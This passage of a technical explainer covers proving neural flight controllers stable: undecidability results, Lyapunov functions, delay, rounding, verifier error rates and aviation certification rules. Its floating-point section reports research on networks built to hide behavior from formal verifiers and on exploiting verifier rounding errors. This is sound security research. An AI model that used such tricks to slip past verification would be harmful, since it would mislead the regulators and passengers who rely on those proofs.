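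Slow learning is dangerous in an unstable aircraft. Suppose damage changes the one-state plant to x⁺ = 1.7x + u, while the actuator limit stays at 1. No controller can then recover from |x| above about 1.43. The old gain of 0.6 makes deviations grow by 10% per step, so an aircraft at x = 0.5 passes 1.43 on the twelfth step. The network has to learn a gain above 0.7 before then, and none of these proofs guarantees how quickly it will learn.

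## What no algorithm can decide, and what takes too long

When a verifier returns "unknown", a faster computer or a better program may settle the question. But no program can decide, for every control loop that contains a neural network, whether the loop is stable, and even checking a finished Lyapunov function can take impractically long in the worst case. These limits apply to whole classes of problems, so how much they matter for a single aircraft depends on the exact problem each one covers.

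### Undecidable stability

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer for every input in a finite time. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, proved that this is true of global asymptotic stability for loops of the form

x⁺ = σ(Ax),

where A is a matrix of rational numbers and σ clips each component to between −1 and 1. Such a loop is a simple recurrent neural network. Since two ReLUs can do the work of each clip, Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, extended the result to linear plants with ReLU controllers. Korda's proof uses a plant with no motion of its own, so the network alone determines the next state.

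The proof works because these loops can imitate any computer. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Two numbers can store the tape, one for the symbols on each side of the machine's reading head. Suppose 0.317 stores the right side and 0.52 stores the left. Moving the head one place to the right transfers the 3 from the right number to the left number. Multiplying 0.317 by 10 and subtracting 3 gives 0.17, and dividing 0.52 by 10 and adding 0.3 gives 0.352.

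Each of these operations is linear, and the clips select the right one by detecting which interval a number lies in. Blondel and colleagues use only even digits, which leaves gaps between the intervals where a continuous function can change from one rule to the next. They also add a variable that can stay at 1 only while the machine runs. Once the machine halts, this variable falls to zero and resets all the others to zero. The loop therefore converges from every starting state exactly when the machine halts from every starting configuration. Hooper had already proved that no algorithm can decide whether a machine halts from every starting configuration.

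The problem is undecidable with three state variables if the network's size is unlimited. It is decidable with one, and the 2001 paper left the case of two open.

Many individual loops are still easy to settle. For example, if the absolute values in each row of A add up to 0.8 or less, the largest component of the state shrinks by at least 20% per step, so the loop is stable. Blondel and colleagues give a procedure that eventually confirms every stable loop of this form. It checks the eigenvalues of A, then computes where the whole cube of possible states goes after each step. Once the resulting set lies strictly inside the cube, the clips have no further effect and the loop converges.

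This procedure may run forever on an unstable loop, and the engineer has no formula for when to give up. For any computable formula, such as 2ⁿ, some stable loops with n state variables take more steps than that to settle.

The same obstacle affects the sum-of-squares search. If a formula could give a polynomial degree that is always high enough to prove a stable loop stable, a program could try every proof up to that degree and declare the loop unstable if none worked. That would decide an undecidable problem, so Korda concludes that no such formula exists.

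Switching between control modes can make stability hard to prove even without a neural network. Blondel and Tsitsiklis showed, in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, that no algorithm can always tell whether the state stays bounded when a system can switch between two linear loops in any order. Engineers can still prove that it does if they find a common Lyapunov function for both loops.

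### Which restrictions make the question decidable

Limiting the claim to a bounded region doesn't help by itself, because every state of x⁺ = σ(Ax) is inside the cube after one step. A time limit helps when the loop is piecewise linear, because a fixed number of steps can then be written as one function with a finite number of linear pieces. To check whether every starting state in a box is within 0.1 of zero after 100 steps, a program can chain 100 copies of the loop together and check each piece of the resulting function.

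A proposed Lyapunov function V also removes the obstacle for a piecewise linear loop, if V is piecewise linear too. The program then has to check only one step from each state, which again involves finitely many pieces. Very close to the equilibrium, none of the clips is active, so the eigenvalues of A determine whether the loop is locally stable.

### A loop with one neuron

A decidable problem can still take too long to solve. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check any proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

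Detailleur and colleagues write that deciding stability is already NP-hard in general when the controller has a single neuron. They cite two sources, but Korda's undecidability theorem doesn't limit the number of neurons. The single-neuron result comes from Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997), in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*, who studied loops of the form

x⁺ = (A₀ + v(cᵀx)A₁)x.

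Here v is the neuron, whose output must level off at both ends, as a sigmoid's does. The proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that m conditions, each involving three of the variables, all hold. Blondel and Tsitsiklis turn the problem into two matrices. If it has a solution, applying the matrices for n + 2 steps in an order that matches the solution multiplies some state by m. If it has none, no order makes any state grow by more than a factor of m − 1.

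The reduction then scales the matrices so that growth by m makes the loop diverge, while growth by m − 1 or less lets it converge. The neuron picks a matrix at each step, and extra state variables store the order of the matrices and repeat it forever. A fast stability test would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

In this loop, the neuron's output multiplies the state, much as the force from a rudder depends on both its deflection and the airspeed. The theorem doesn't cover a single ReLU, because its output grows without limit, but it does cover a clipping function built from two ReLUs.

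The construction needs a large plant, even though the neuron is small. A puzzle with 10 variables and 40 conditions needs 463 state variables, and even a puzzle with three variables and one condition needs 13. A typical aircraft model has 12, so this construction gives no reason to think that such a model is hard to analyze.

### Checking a finished Lyapunov function

Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a given ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in co-NP. In a co-NP problem, a short counterexample proves a "no" answer, but a "yes" answer may have no short proof. The counterexample here is one state where V is not positive or does not decrease. An auditor can therefore check a "falsified" result with a single evaluation, but may have to rerun the whole computation to check a "verified" one.

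The two Lyapunov conditions are hard to check for different reasons. Checking that V is positive is easy once the program has the corners of all V's linear pieces, but with 100 neurons in one hidden layer, V can have up to 5,051 pieces for two state variables and about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ for twelve. Checking that V decreases can be hard even on a single piece, because the equations of motion may be quadratic there, and finding the maximum of a quadratic function over a many-sided region is NP-hard in general.

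These results describe how verification time grows with problem size in the worst case. They do not predict the time for one controller of fixed size, especially one trained to be easy to verify. They are therefore consistent with the planar quadrotor proof that took under a minute and with Hyperlyve's runs of a few seconds on ten state variables.

### A stable system with no polynomial Lyapunov function

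Converse Lyapunov theorems guarantee that a stable system has a Lyapunov function, and Korda notes that every asymptotically stable loop of the kind studied in that paper has a smooth one. But the usual construction, as in Zubov's function, adds up some measure of the state along its whole future trajectory. That requires knowing the trajectories, which engineers hoped to avoid. In practice they search a limited family of functions, which may not contain a valid one.

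The system

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂

is the Hyperlyve test case that converges from every starting state, although some trajectories first leave the box. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients*, give the Lyapunov function

V = ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂².

To check it, let s = x₁²/(1 + x₁²), which is always at least 0 and below 1. Then

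V̇ = −2(x₂ − s/2)² − 2s(1 − s/4),

which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium.

Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved in 2011 that no polynomial can serve as a Lyapunov function for this system over the whole plane. The proof in Ahmadi's thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), compares a candidate V at two points on a trajectory. The trajectory starts at (k, k) and reaches (eᵏ⁻¹, 1) after a time of ln k, so V must be lower at the second point. But a polynomial's value at (k, k) grows only like a power of k, while its value at (eᵏ⁻¹, 1) grows exponentially if V varies with x₁ along the line x₂ = 1. For large enough k, V is therefore higher at the second point. If V is constant along that line, the same argument works with a different line. The logarithm avoids the problem because it turns the exponential growth of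 x₁ into linear growth.

The result depends on including states arbitrarily far from the equilibrium. Inside the circle of radius 1, the polynomial x₁² + x₂² is a valid Lyapunov function. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, cite a theorem by Peet that polynomial systems with locally exponential convergence have polynomial Lyapunov functions on closed, bounded sets. Yarbrough and colleagues chose a ReLU network for this system because no polynomial works globally, but one might still work on the box they tested.

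Korda proved a similar result for polynomial plants with neural controllers. If the loop has a twice-differentiable Lyapunov function that is at least ‖x‖² and falls by at least ‖x‖² per step, then it also has a polynomial one on any closed, bounded set. Korda could not show that every exponentially stable loop has such a twice-differentiable function.

Aircraft operate in a bounded range of speeds and angles, so these theorems are encouraging, but they don't give the degree of the polynomial. *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi, 2011) describes two-variable systems with only cubic terms for which the necessary degree can be arbitrarily high. Ahmadi conjectured that stable systems whose terms all have the same degree always have a polynomial Lyapunov function, but *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector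 Field* (2026) reports a counterexample.

Ahmadi and El Khadir also found a stable two-variable system of degree seven that has no polynomial Lyapunov function, even in a tiny neighborhood of the equilibrium. Its convergence there must be slower than exponential, because otherwise the linearized system would give a quadratic Lyapunov function. Engineers normally design flight controllers to converge exponentially near trim, so they are unlikely to encounter this case.

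### Twelve state variables

A rigid aircraft usually has 12 state variables, three each for position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate. Dividing each variable's range into ten pieces gives 100 boxes for two variables and 10¹² for twelve. Checking 10¹² boxes would take about 12 days at a million boxes per second, a rate that the planar quadrotor proof reached. With twenty pieces per variable, it would take 130 years.

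Adaptive splitting reduces the number of boxes because the verifier divides only those it could not settle. Suppose it halves every edge of a box when it splits, and a tenth of the new boxes need splitting again. With six variables, four levels of splitting then produce about 20,000 boxes, compared with 16.8 million on a uniform grid. With twelve variables, the same rule still produces 2.8 × 10¹¹ boxes.

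Sum-of-squares methods don't divide the state space, and at a fixed degree their matrices grow only polynomially with the number of state variables. Korda reports examples with up to 50 state variables.

Decomposition can reduce the computation much further. In still air, an aircraft's two horizontal coordinates and its heading don't affect the forces on it, and altitude has only a slow effect through air density. A proof about speed, attitude and rotation can drop the first three and treat altitude as a parameter, which leaves eight variables. Engineers often split these into four for motion in the vertical plane and four for sideways motion, roll and yaw. Two grids of four variables have 20,000 boxes in total, compared with 10⁸ for one grid of eight.

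The proof must then account for how the two groups affect each other. Take one variable from each group, and suppose that

x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.2y, y⁺ = 0.2x + 0.5y.

If we treat y as an outside disturbance of size at most Y, |x| eventually falls to 0.4Y or less. The same reasoning limits |y| to 0.4 times the bound on |x|. Alternating between these two steps shrinks both bounds to zero, which proves convergence without examining x and y together. In a motion like the falling leaf, where roll and yaw strongly affect the rest of the aircraft's motion, the coupling may be too strong for this method to work.

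### What a failed proof means

Suppose the coupling is 0.6 in both directions. Each bound is then 1.2 times the other, so they never shrink and the proof fails. This loop really is unstable, because a state with x = y grows by 10% per step. But if we change the sign of one coupling, so that

x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.6y, y⁺ = −0.6x + 0.5y,

the proof fails in exactly the same way, even though the state's distance from zero now shrinks by 22% per step. The method considers only the size of each coupling, so it cannot tell the two loops apart.

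A failed proof does not show that the aircraft is unstable. Showing instability takes separate evidence, such as a diverging trajectory or, for a discrete-time loop, an eigenvalue of the linearized loop with magnitude above 1. The states where the candidate Lyapunov function V failed to decrease are a sensible place to start looking for a diverging trajectory. If the search finds nothing, the loop's stability remains unknown.

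## From the proven model to the flying aircraft

A proof applies to equations that only approximate the aircraft. The controller runs at intervals, on a computer that rounds its results. The program that produced the proof may also contain mistakes.

### Errors in the aerodynamic model

Engineers build an aerodynamic model largely from wind-tunnel measurements. They tabulate the forces at chosen speeds, angles and control deflections, interpolate between the entries, and correct the tables after flight tests. A proof can still cover the real aircraft if someone can bound the model's error.

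Suppose the one-state aircraft's next state always differs from the model's prediction by an error d of size at most 0.2. This error has the same effect as a gust of that size, so the same robust conditions apply. The two-neuron controller brings |x| down to about 0.4 or less from every starting state with |x| < 8.

Models are often most accurate near trim. If the error is at most 10% of the deviation, so that |d| ≤ 0.1|x|, then |x⁺| ≤ 0.6|x| near zero and the aircraft still converges to trim. But once the command reaches its limit, the worst-case |x⁺| is 1.2|x| − 1, which is smaller than |x| only when |x| < 5, so the error halves the region of guaranteed recovery.

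Stall is harder to bound. The air separates from the wing, and lift can drop sharply over a small change in angle of attack. The flow may reattach only at a lower angle than it separated at, so the lift also depends on what the aircraft did before. A table that uses only the current angle cannot represent this. Ice changes the shape of the wing, which usually adds drag and brings on stall at a smaller angle. An error bound measured on a clean wing doesn't apply to an iced one, so the proof has to treat ice as a separate case, like a failure.

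A real airframe also bends and vibrates, and moving the control surfaces can excite the vibration. The error then grows with the controller's commands. The small-gain theorem covers such cases. Each of two connected systems has a gain, the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal, and the loop is stable if the product of the two gains is below 1. In the example, x⁺ = 0.5x + d near zero, so errors of up to 1 eventually produce deviations of up to 2 and commands of up to 1.2. If bending never causes an error larger than γ times the largest command, the loop is stable when 1.2γ < 1, or γ < 0.83 approximately. Jasim (2021) notes in *Formal Methods for the Design and Verification of UAV Feedback Controls* that engineers can measure bounds of this kind in experiments.

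Experiments cover only finitely many conditions. Suppose tests at every 0.1 units of x find that the model's error is at most 0.03. To bound the error between test points, engineers must know how quickly it can change. If it changes by at most 0.2 per unit of x, the error is at most 0.04 everywhere, because no state is more than 0.05 from a test point. The figure of 0.2 is an assumption about the aircraft, and it is least reliable near stall, where the forces change abruptly. More tests can make the figure more credible, but a verifier cannot derive it, because the verifier works only from the equations that engineers supply.

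### Sampling and delay

A continuous-time proof assumes that the controller responds instantly at every moment, but a flight computer reads the sensors, takes time to compute a command, and holds that command until the next update.

Sampling alone can invalidate the proof. Take the plant ẋ = x + u with the controller u = −kx. In continuous time, V(x) = x² proves convergence for every k above 1. If the computer updates the command every 0.1 seconds and holds it in between, each update gives

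x⁺ = 1.105x − 0.105kx.

For k above about 20, each update multiplies x by a number below −1, and the loop diverges.

The one-state example already runs in discrete steps, but its commands take effect immediately. Suppose they arrive one step late. Let y be the previous state, so that near zero

x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.6y, y⁺ = x.

Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the deviation over the next six steps is 1.1, 0.61, 0.01, −0.35, −0.40 and −0.22. The loop still converges, but the aircraft first moves away from equilibrium and then overshoots it. The oscillation shrinks by about 23% per step, whereas without the delay the deviation shrinks by 50% per step.

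The function V = |x| no longer works, because |x| rises in the first step. The proof needs the previous state as an extra variable and a new function,

V(x, y) = x² − 1.1xy + 0.6y².

V(x, y) is positive everywhere except at zero. Multiplying out its next value gives exactly 0.6V(x, y), so V falls by 40% at every step while the command stays within its limits.

With two steps of delay, the same controller is unstable, and the oscillation grows by about 0.4% per step. Faster controllers become unstable with even less delay. For example, the controller u = −clip(1.1x, −1, 1) removes a small deviation in one step when there is no delay, but diverges with a single step of delay.

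The proof therefore has to include the longest permitted delay, and engineers must show that the software always finishes in time. If the delay varies, the loop switches between different equations, so separate proofs for each delay are not enough, for the same reason that separate proofs for each failure mode are not enough.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most of the proofs treat the network's weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers use floating-point or fixed-point numbers. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, and fixed-point numbers keep a fixed number of digits after the point.

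Ordinary rounding acts like a small gust. If a fixed-point controller rounds each command to the nearest 0.01, the error is at most 0.005, and |x| eventually falls to about 0.01 or less. It generally doesn't reach zero, because when |x| is below about 0.008, the correction rounds to zero and the deviation grows by 10% per step until it is large enough to produce a nonzero correction.

Rounding can do much more damage when large numbers cancel. The two useless neurons described earlier contribute K·ReLU(x − 5) and −K·ReLU(x − 5) to the command, which add up to zero. If K is 10⁸ and x is 6, the correct command is −1. But in 32-bit floating point, neighboring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so −1 + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸, and subtracting 10⁸ leaves a command of 0. The deviation then grows by 10% at every step, and the aircraft never recovers, even though a valid proof shows that the exact controller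 would bring it back. If the computer adds the two large terms first, they cancel and the command is correct.

The order of additions can differ between processors and software libraries, and on parallel hardware it can change from run to run. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that verifiers that ignore rounding can produce false results, which an attacker can exploit systematically. For a trained network, they efficiently found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's result.

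Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even verifiers that handle rounding carefully bound the output a network would have in exact arithmetic, which can differ from its output on the computer that runs it. They altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behavior depended on the precision or the order of the arithmetic. The altered networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. One of them switched between these results when the same graphics processor handled ten images at a time instead of one.

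Researchers tested eight verifiers, including one that α,β-CROWN builds on, and each missed the hidden behavior in at least two of four tests. In one of those two, the behavior had not appeared in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, but doing the additions in a different order would have triggered it.

The designers built these networks to fail, so the results don't show how often an ordinary controller would fail this way. An accidental failure on this scale seems unlikely in a small network with moderate weights. The risk is greater for a regulator who receives a finished network from a vendor and cannot rule out tampering.

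Szász and colleagues suggest running the network on a deterministic computer. If the verifier computes its bounds with the same order of operations, precision and rounding as that computer, the bounds cover the network's actual output. The researchers did not build such a verifier. Flight controllers with a few dozen neurons should suit this approach, because one processor core can evaluate them in a fixed order. Fixed-point arithmetic is another option, since its rounding errors have known limits.

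### How often verifiers are wrong

Verifiers also make numerical errors. As Szász and colleagues explain, an attack by Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploits errors in the optimization solvers that some verifiers use. It caused three of the eight verifiers in their tests to give wrong results.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives a rough idea of how often current tools are wrong. The competition's organizers first had to decide what counted as a valid counterexample near the boundary of a property. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that fell outside the required limits, as long as they were within a small tolerance. A property could therefore be true on the exact region but false on the slightly larger region the tolerance allowed, so two opposite answers could both count as correct.

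In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the limits exactly. The organizers ran the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output violated the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had claimed a proof lost 150 points. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still received 10 points, but no tool lost points for claiming a proof. The organizers acknowledge that this check isn't fully conclusive, because their reference run also rounds its results.

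Across the main track's 3,373 instances, the organizers counted these wrong results:

| Tool | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |
| Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v, Bright | 0 |

The counts include cases where a tool reported a violation but gave no valid counterexample. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on one benchmark of sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN's only error came on a benchmark whose designers had deliberately hidden counterexamples.

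The true number of false proofs may be higher, because a false proof is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox bases its "proofs" on sampling and optimization, and its developer describes them as unsound, but it still received credit for 204 of them. On a benchmark of image classifiers, ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN claimed 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. Its proofs may all be correct, but the score doesn't establish that. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

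On the quadrotor stability benchmark, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 80 instances, each proving 68 and finding counterexamples to the other 12. No other tool proved any instance. Separately written programs are less likely to share a bug, but these two use similar bounds and could share a mistake in the method. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in about two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It made no known errors in the main track, but few engineers would want to base a flight-safety argument on that record alone.

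### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can instead write out its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. Take the earlier claim that x falls by at least 0.1 per step on [1, 9]. The fall is F = −0.1x − 1 + h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two neurons. The verifier's certificate could be the three multipliers 1, 1 and 0.05 in

F − 0.1 = 1·(h₁ − 0.6x − 1) + 1·(0.55x − 0.55 − h₂) + 0.05·(9 − x).

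None of the three brackets can be negative on this interval, the first by the definition of ReLU, the second because the straight line lies above h₂, and the third because x ≤ 9. The checker confirms these facts and multiplies out the equation using exact fractions. As with the sum-of-squares identities, a bug in the search cannot produce a false proof that passes.

If the verifier splits the region, the certificate needs multipliers for each piece, and the checker must confirm that the pieces cover the whole region. Such certificates can be long. For Shi and colleagues' planar quadrotor, the verifier examined 154 million boxes. Sum-of-squares proofs are usually more compact because a single identity can cover a whole region.

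The VNN-COMP organizers want to eventually require checkable proofs, which would expose any false claim of proof in the competition's results, even when no tool finds a counterexample. They cite a growing line of research, including *Neural network verification with proof production* (Isac and colleagues, 2022), *Abstraction-based proof production in formal verification of neural networks* (Elboher and colleagues, 2025) and, most recently, *Generating and checking DNN verification proofs* (2026), whose authors include NeuralSAT's two developers.

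A checker still cannot determine whether the engineers specified the right problem. In Wu and colleagues' work on the vertical-takeoff aircraft, the verifier returned a correct result for the wrong region.

### Three stages of a full argument

Jasim and Veres (2023), in *Verification framework for control theory of aircraft*, outline a three-stage argument. Engineers first verify the control theory, then verify the software that implements it, and finally show that digitization doesn't significantly change the results of the first stage.

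Their own work covers the first stage, for a conventional multi-rotor controller. They used Isabelle, a proof assistant in which a person guides the proof and the computer checks each step, to verify the controller's equations and its Lyapunov proof. For a neural controller, the theorem that connects the verifier's inequality to stability would need to be checked in the same way. A formal proof would have exposed the gap in Hyperlyve's claim of stability throughout a box, because it would have had to show that trajectories stay inside the box.

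Jasim arranges the stages differently, starting with a precise definition of how the aircraft, sensors and actuators may vary. This makes the assumptions about the physical aircraft explicit.

For the one-state example, suppose the tests support a model error of at most 0.04, rounding adds at most 0.005, and commands arrive one step late. A single error of 1 then causes later deviations of 1, 1.1, 0.61, 0.01, −0.35 and so on, whose sizes add up to about 4.25. In the worst case, where all the errors reinforce one another, a total error of up to 0.045 per step can push |x| to about 0.19. Without the delay, the deviations would be 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, adding up to 2, and the limit would be 0.09.

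The first stage would prove the bound of 0.19 for starting states small enough that the command never reaches its limit. The second would prove that the code computes the specified network and always finishes within one step. The third would prove the rounding bound of 0.005. No stage would prove the bound of 0.04 on the model error. If a later flight test found an error of 0.08, all three proofs would still be valid, but the aircraft could stay as far as 0.36 from equilibrium.

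## What regulators ask for, and what a monitor adds

Before an aircraft enters service, its manufacturer must convince a regulator that the whole safety argument holds, including the assumptions that no proof covers. Regulators have established ways of judging conventional flight control laws. A formal proof fits some of them well, but the rules for software were not written for trained networks.

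### How a conventional law gains approval

Engineers first measure how far the control loop is from instability. Military specifications commonly require a loop to stay stable when its commands are twice or half as strong as intended, in addition to the 45° phase margin that the X-29 missed. If we multiply every command in the one-state example by g, the loop near zero becomes

x⁺ = (1.1 − 0.6g)x,

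which converges for any g between 1/6 and 3.5, so the example passes easily.

This calculation covers only small deviations. The Lyapunov function V(x) = |x| extends it to larger ones, by the same argument used for a partial loss of control power. V falls whenever 0 < |x| < 5 for both g = 0.5 and g = 2, so it also falls for every g in between. This proves the required gain margin even at states where the actuator is at its limit.

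Simulation, ground tests and flight tests come next. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) sets out such a program for the neural networks on NASA's modified F-15. It covers gain and phase margins, the effects of component failures, response times under the heaviest computing load, and pilot evaluation. Engineers also had to check the pre-trained network's output between the wind-tunnel data points, in case it jumped there. That network supplied aerodynamic coefficients to the flight control system and did not command the control surfaces itself.

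Testing alone cannot establish the reliability that passenger aircraft need. For large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Regulators therefore also examine how engineers designed the system and checked each part of it.

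### Why full code coverage proves little about a network

For software, most of that examination follows DO-178C. Engineers trace each line of code to a requirement and test every requirement. They then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that these tests exercised, because code that no test reaches may do something no requirement calls for. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision, and at Level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

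A network's behavior depends mostly on its weights, which this method does not examine. Suppose the program for the two-neuron controller loops over the neurons, computing each one's weighted sum z and returning z if it is positive and zero otherwise. A single test at x = 0 activates the first neuron but not the second, so it executes every statement and covers both outcomes of the only decision about a neuron, which has just one condition.

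The correct command at x = 0 is zero, so the test passes. It would also pass if training had reversed the sign of every command, even though that controller would make small deviations grow by 70% per step. Requirement-based tests at other states would catch an error this crude. But a larger network can fail in a small part of the state space that the tests miss, and coverage would still be 100%.

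Traceability fails for a similar reason. In a hand-designed law, an engineer can trace the gain of 0.6 to a requirement that small deviations halve at each step. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) gives the example of a network whose thousands of weights nobody can trace to higher-level requirements. Engineers can still trace the code to the trained network, since the code has to carry out the network's specified arithmetic, but they can't trace the network to the needs of the aircraft.

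### Where a formal proof fits

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets a manufacturer replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method must be sound, and the manufacturer must justify every assumption. If proofs replace the tests that would have measured coverage, the manufacturer must show that the proofs cover every requirement, that the requirements are complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unneeded parts. The manufacturer must still run some tests on the actual flight computer, because a proof about source code does not cover the hardware.

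For a neural controller, DO-333 suits the claim that the code computes the specified network to within, say, 0.005. A Lyapunov proof concerns the aircraft and the controller together, so it belongs one level up, where engineers show that the specified network is the right one for the aircraft. It can supply part of the link that traceability no longer provides, by showing that the weights together meet the stability requirement even though no one can explain why a particular weight is 0.37.

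Under DO-178C, a tool that replaces a verification step, such as a neural network verifier, must be qualified if nobody checks its output. Since verifiers sometimes report false proofs, a manufacturer might prefer to qualify only a small program that checks the verifier's proofs.

The FAA is also studying a more flexible scheme called Overarching Properties. An applicant argues for intent (the specification describes what people need), correctness (the system meets the specification) and innocuity (nothing else in the system causes unacceptable harm). The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. A proof over a whole region helps because it also covers behavior that engineers did not think to test. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) tries the scheme on an example system that aligns an aircraft with a runway, at design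 assurance level A, the most demanding level. The example is meant to develop the argument, not to gain approval for a product.

### The rules in late 2026

EASA's AI-specific material is still largely guidance and proposals. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists two main steps. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

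Certification projects can go ahead before these rules are in place. EASA has already applied its first two concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for unusual designs. EASA describes the systems in these projects as support for users such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing the industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. Their committee began in 2019, and its first document, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explained why engineers cannot reliably use existing standards for AI. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August, and SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from the same month, gave a publication target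 of June 2026.

None of these bodies rules out safety-critical uses, but all expect to reach them gradually. EASA asks for more evidence as the risk and people's reliance on the system increase. Its framework has four levels, from background data analysis at Level 0 to advanced automation at Level 3, where people may have little or no chance to intervene in real time. A network that moves control surfaces many times a second would presumably fall under Level 2 or 3, because no pilot can approve each command. EASA added Level 3 to the concept paper only in Proposed Issue 03.

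The FAA wants companies to start with less critical functions. It considers its general regulations adequate for trained networks, since they require any system to perform its function and limit the effects of failures. But it considers the existing guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate. In 2024 it estimated that regulators might agree on methods for highly critical networks between 2027 and 2029. Approval may come sooner for small drones. The FAA suggests that Level D, at which DO-178C does not require structural coverage, could be enough for some of their systems, even ones whose failure could cause a loss of control.

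Learning in flight is much further off. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can assess each version of a learned system before release, which is impossible for a network that changes during a flight. The FAA gives learning systems lower priority and expected them to remain in early research for more than three years.

Engineers can use reinforcement learning in a simulator and then fix the weights, so its inclusion in EASA's Proposed Issue 03 doesn't imply approval of learning in flight. The committee behind ARP6983/ED-324 is treating reinforcement learning separately. EUROCAE's WG-114 work list includes an analysis of the standard's gaps on reinforcement learning, due in June 2027, which suggests that the standard won't fully cover controllers trained this way.

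The FAA says formal methods need more research. Its roadmap calls for a study of how well formal and numerical methods can analyze AI during training and qualification, and schedules the work on numerical methods for the second quarter of 2026. The roadmap also raises the possibility of criteria for choosing suitable formal methods, but does not specify what a manufacturer would have to prove.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of EASA's draft, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behavior of a learned system and aims for limited, managed uncertainty instead. That position is realistic for a network that processes camera images, but less so for a controller with 16 neurons and six inputs. For a controller that small, a verifier can cover every state within set bounds on each variable, though only for the modeled aircraft.

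### ForMuLA and the certification record

In the ForMuLA project, which reported in April 2023, EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace tested formal methods on a deep network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground.

They found that formal methods, together with statistical techniques, could provide evidence for several of EASA's objectives, including data quality, robustness and intended behavior. They also checked stability, but in the input-output sense, because a bearing estimator has no closed loop to stabilize.

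*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) describes verifying a network for the same kind of task. The properties checked include monotonicity, which for a bearing could mean that stronger signs of wear never raise the estimated remaining life. To make the problem manageable for existing tools, the researchers replaced properties of the whole input space with a representative set of smaller checks. These checks can reveal errors and increase confidence, but they don't prove that the properties hold for the inputs between them. EASA and Collins likewise concluded that the tools needed to scale better, especially for networks with many inputs.

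ForMuLA shows that a regulator is willing to consider formal evidence about a network. But it gives little guidance on flight control, where an error can take effect within a second and the proof has to cover the aircraft as well as the network.

No regulator appears to have certified a neural network for primary flight control, the function that moves an aircraft's main control surfaces. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes AI in commercial aviation as still limited to supporting decisions. The closest certified system may be ACAS X, which helps aircraft avoid collisions and whose risk models, according to the FAA, came from machine learning. Research aircraft such as NASA's F-15 have flown with neural networks, but permission for a test flight with a trained crew requires much less evidence than certification for passenger service.

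### A monitor and a backup

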